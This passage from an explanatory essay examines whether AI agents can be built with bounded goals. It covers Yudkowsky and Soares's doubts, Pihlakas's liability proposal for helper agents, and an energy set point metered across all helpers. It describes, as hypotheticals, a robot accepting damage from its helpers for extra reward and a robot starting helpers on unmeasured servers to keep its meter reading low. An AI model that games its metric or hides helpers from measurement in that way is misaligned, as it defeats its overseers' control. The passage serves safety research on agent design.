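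In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can produce an agent with such a restraint. They predict that a penalty for trying too hard would create a surface habit, which would disappear as the agent became capable of very difficult work. They think a rule to push the world in one direction is simpler and more stable than a rule to push it a little and build nothing that pushes harder. They also expect companies to avoid lazy agents because such agents would earn them less money. This is easier to believe, since a warehouse owner would want the extra boxes, than the prediction about training, which they don't support with an experiment and which is therefore hard to weigh.

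### Who answers for the helper?

Pihlakas's remaining reply is that the main agent is responsible for whatever its helper does, and that the law shouldn't allow anyone to release helpers without control. In the post, he says that multi-agent systems will probably need a hierarchy of authority, with audits that hold those at the top liable when a subordinate system does something unsafe.

Liability affects an agent's choices only if it changes the agent's score. If a robot earns one point per box and loses a fixed 10 points whenever its helper causes damage, it will accept the damage for 11 extra boxes. If the owner pays the fine and the robot's score doesn't change, the fine gives the robot no reason to prevent the damage. Liability may still influence the owner, who can refuse to let the robot start helpers.

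A designer could go further and make the total energy used by the robot and all its helpers into a need, with a set point chosen for the job. This total has no natural maximum, unlike the charge in one battery, so the squared loss can keep growing. If the set point is 1 and the helpers use 1,000 units, the loss is about 10 million with w = 10. The robot would then favor small helpers that stop early and that build only helpers of the same kind. This works only if the meter covers every helper. If the robot can start a helper on an unmeasured server, it can keep the reading at 1 while the real total rises, which in effect resets its own need.
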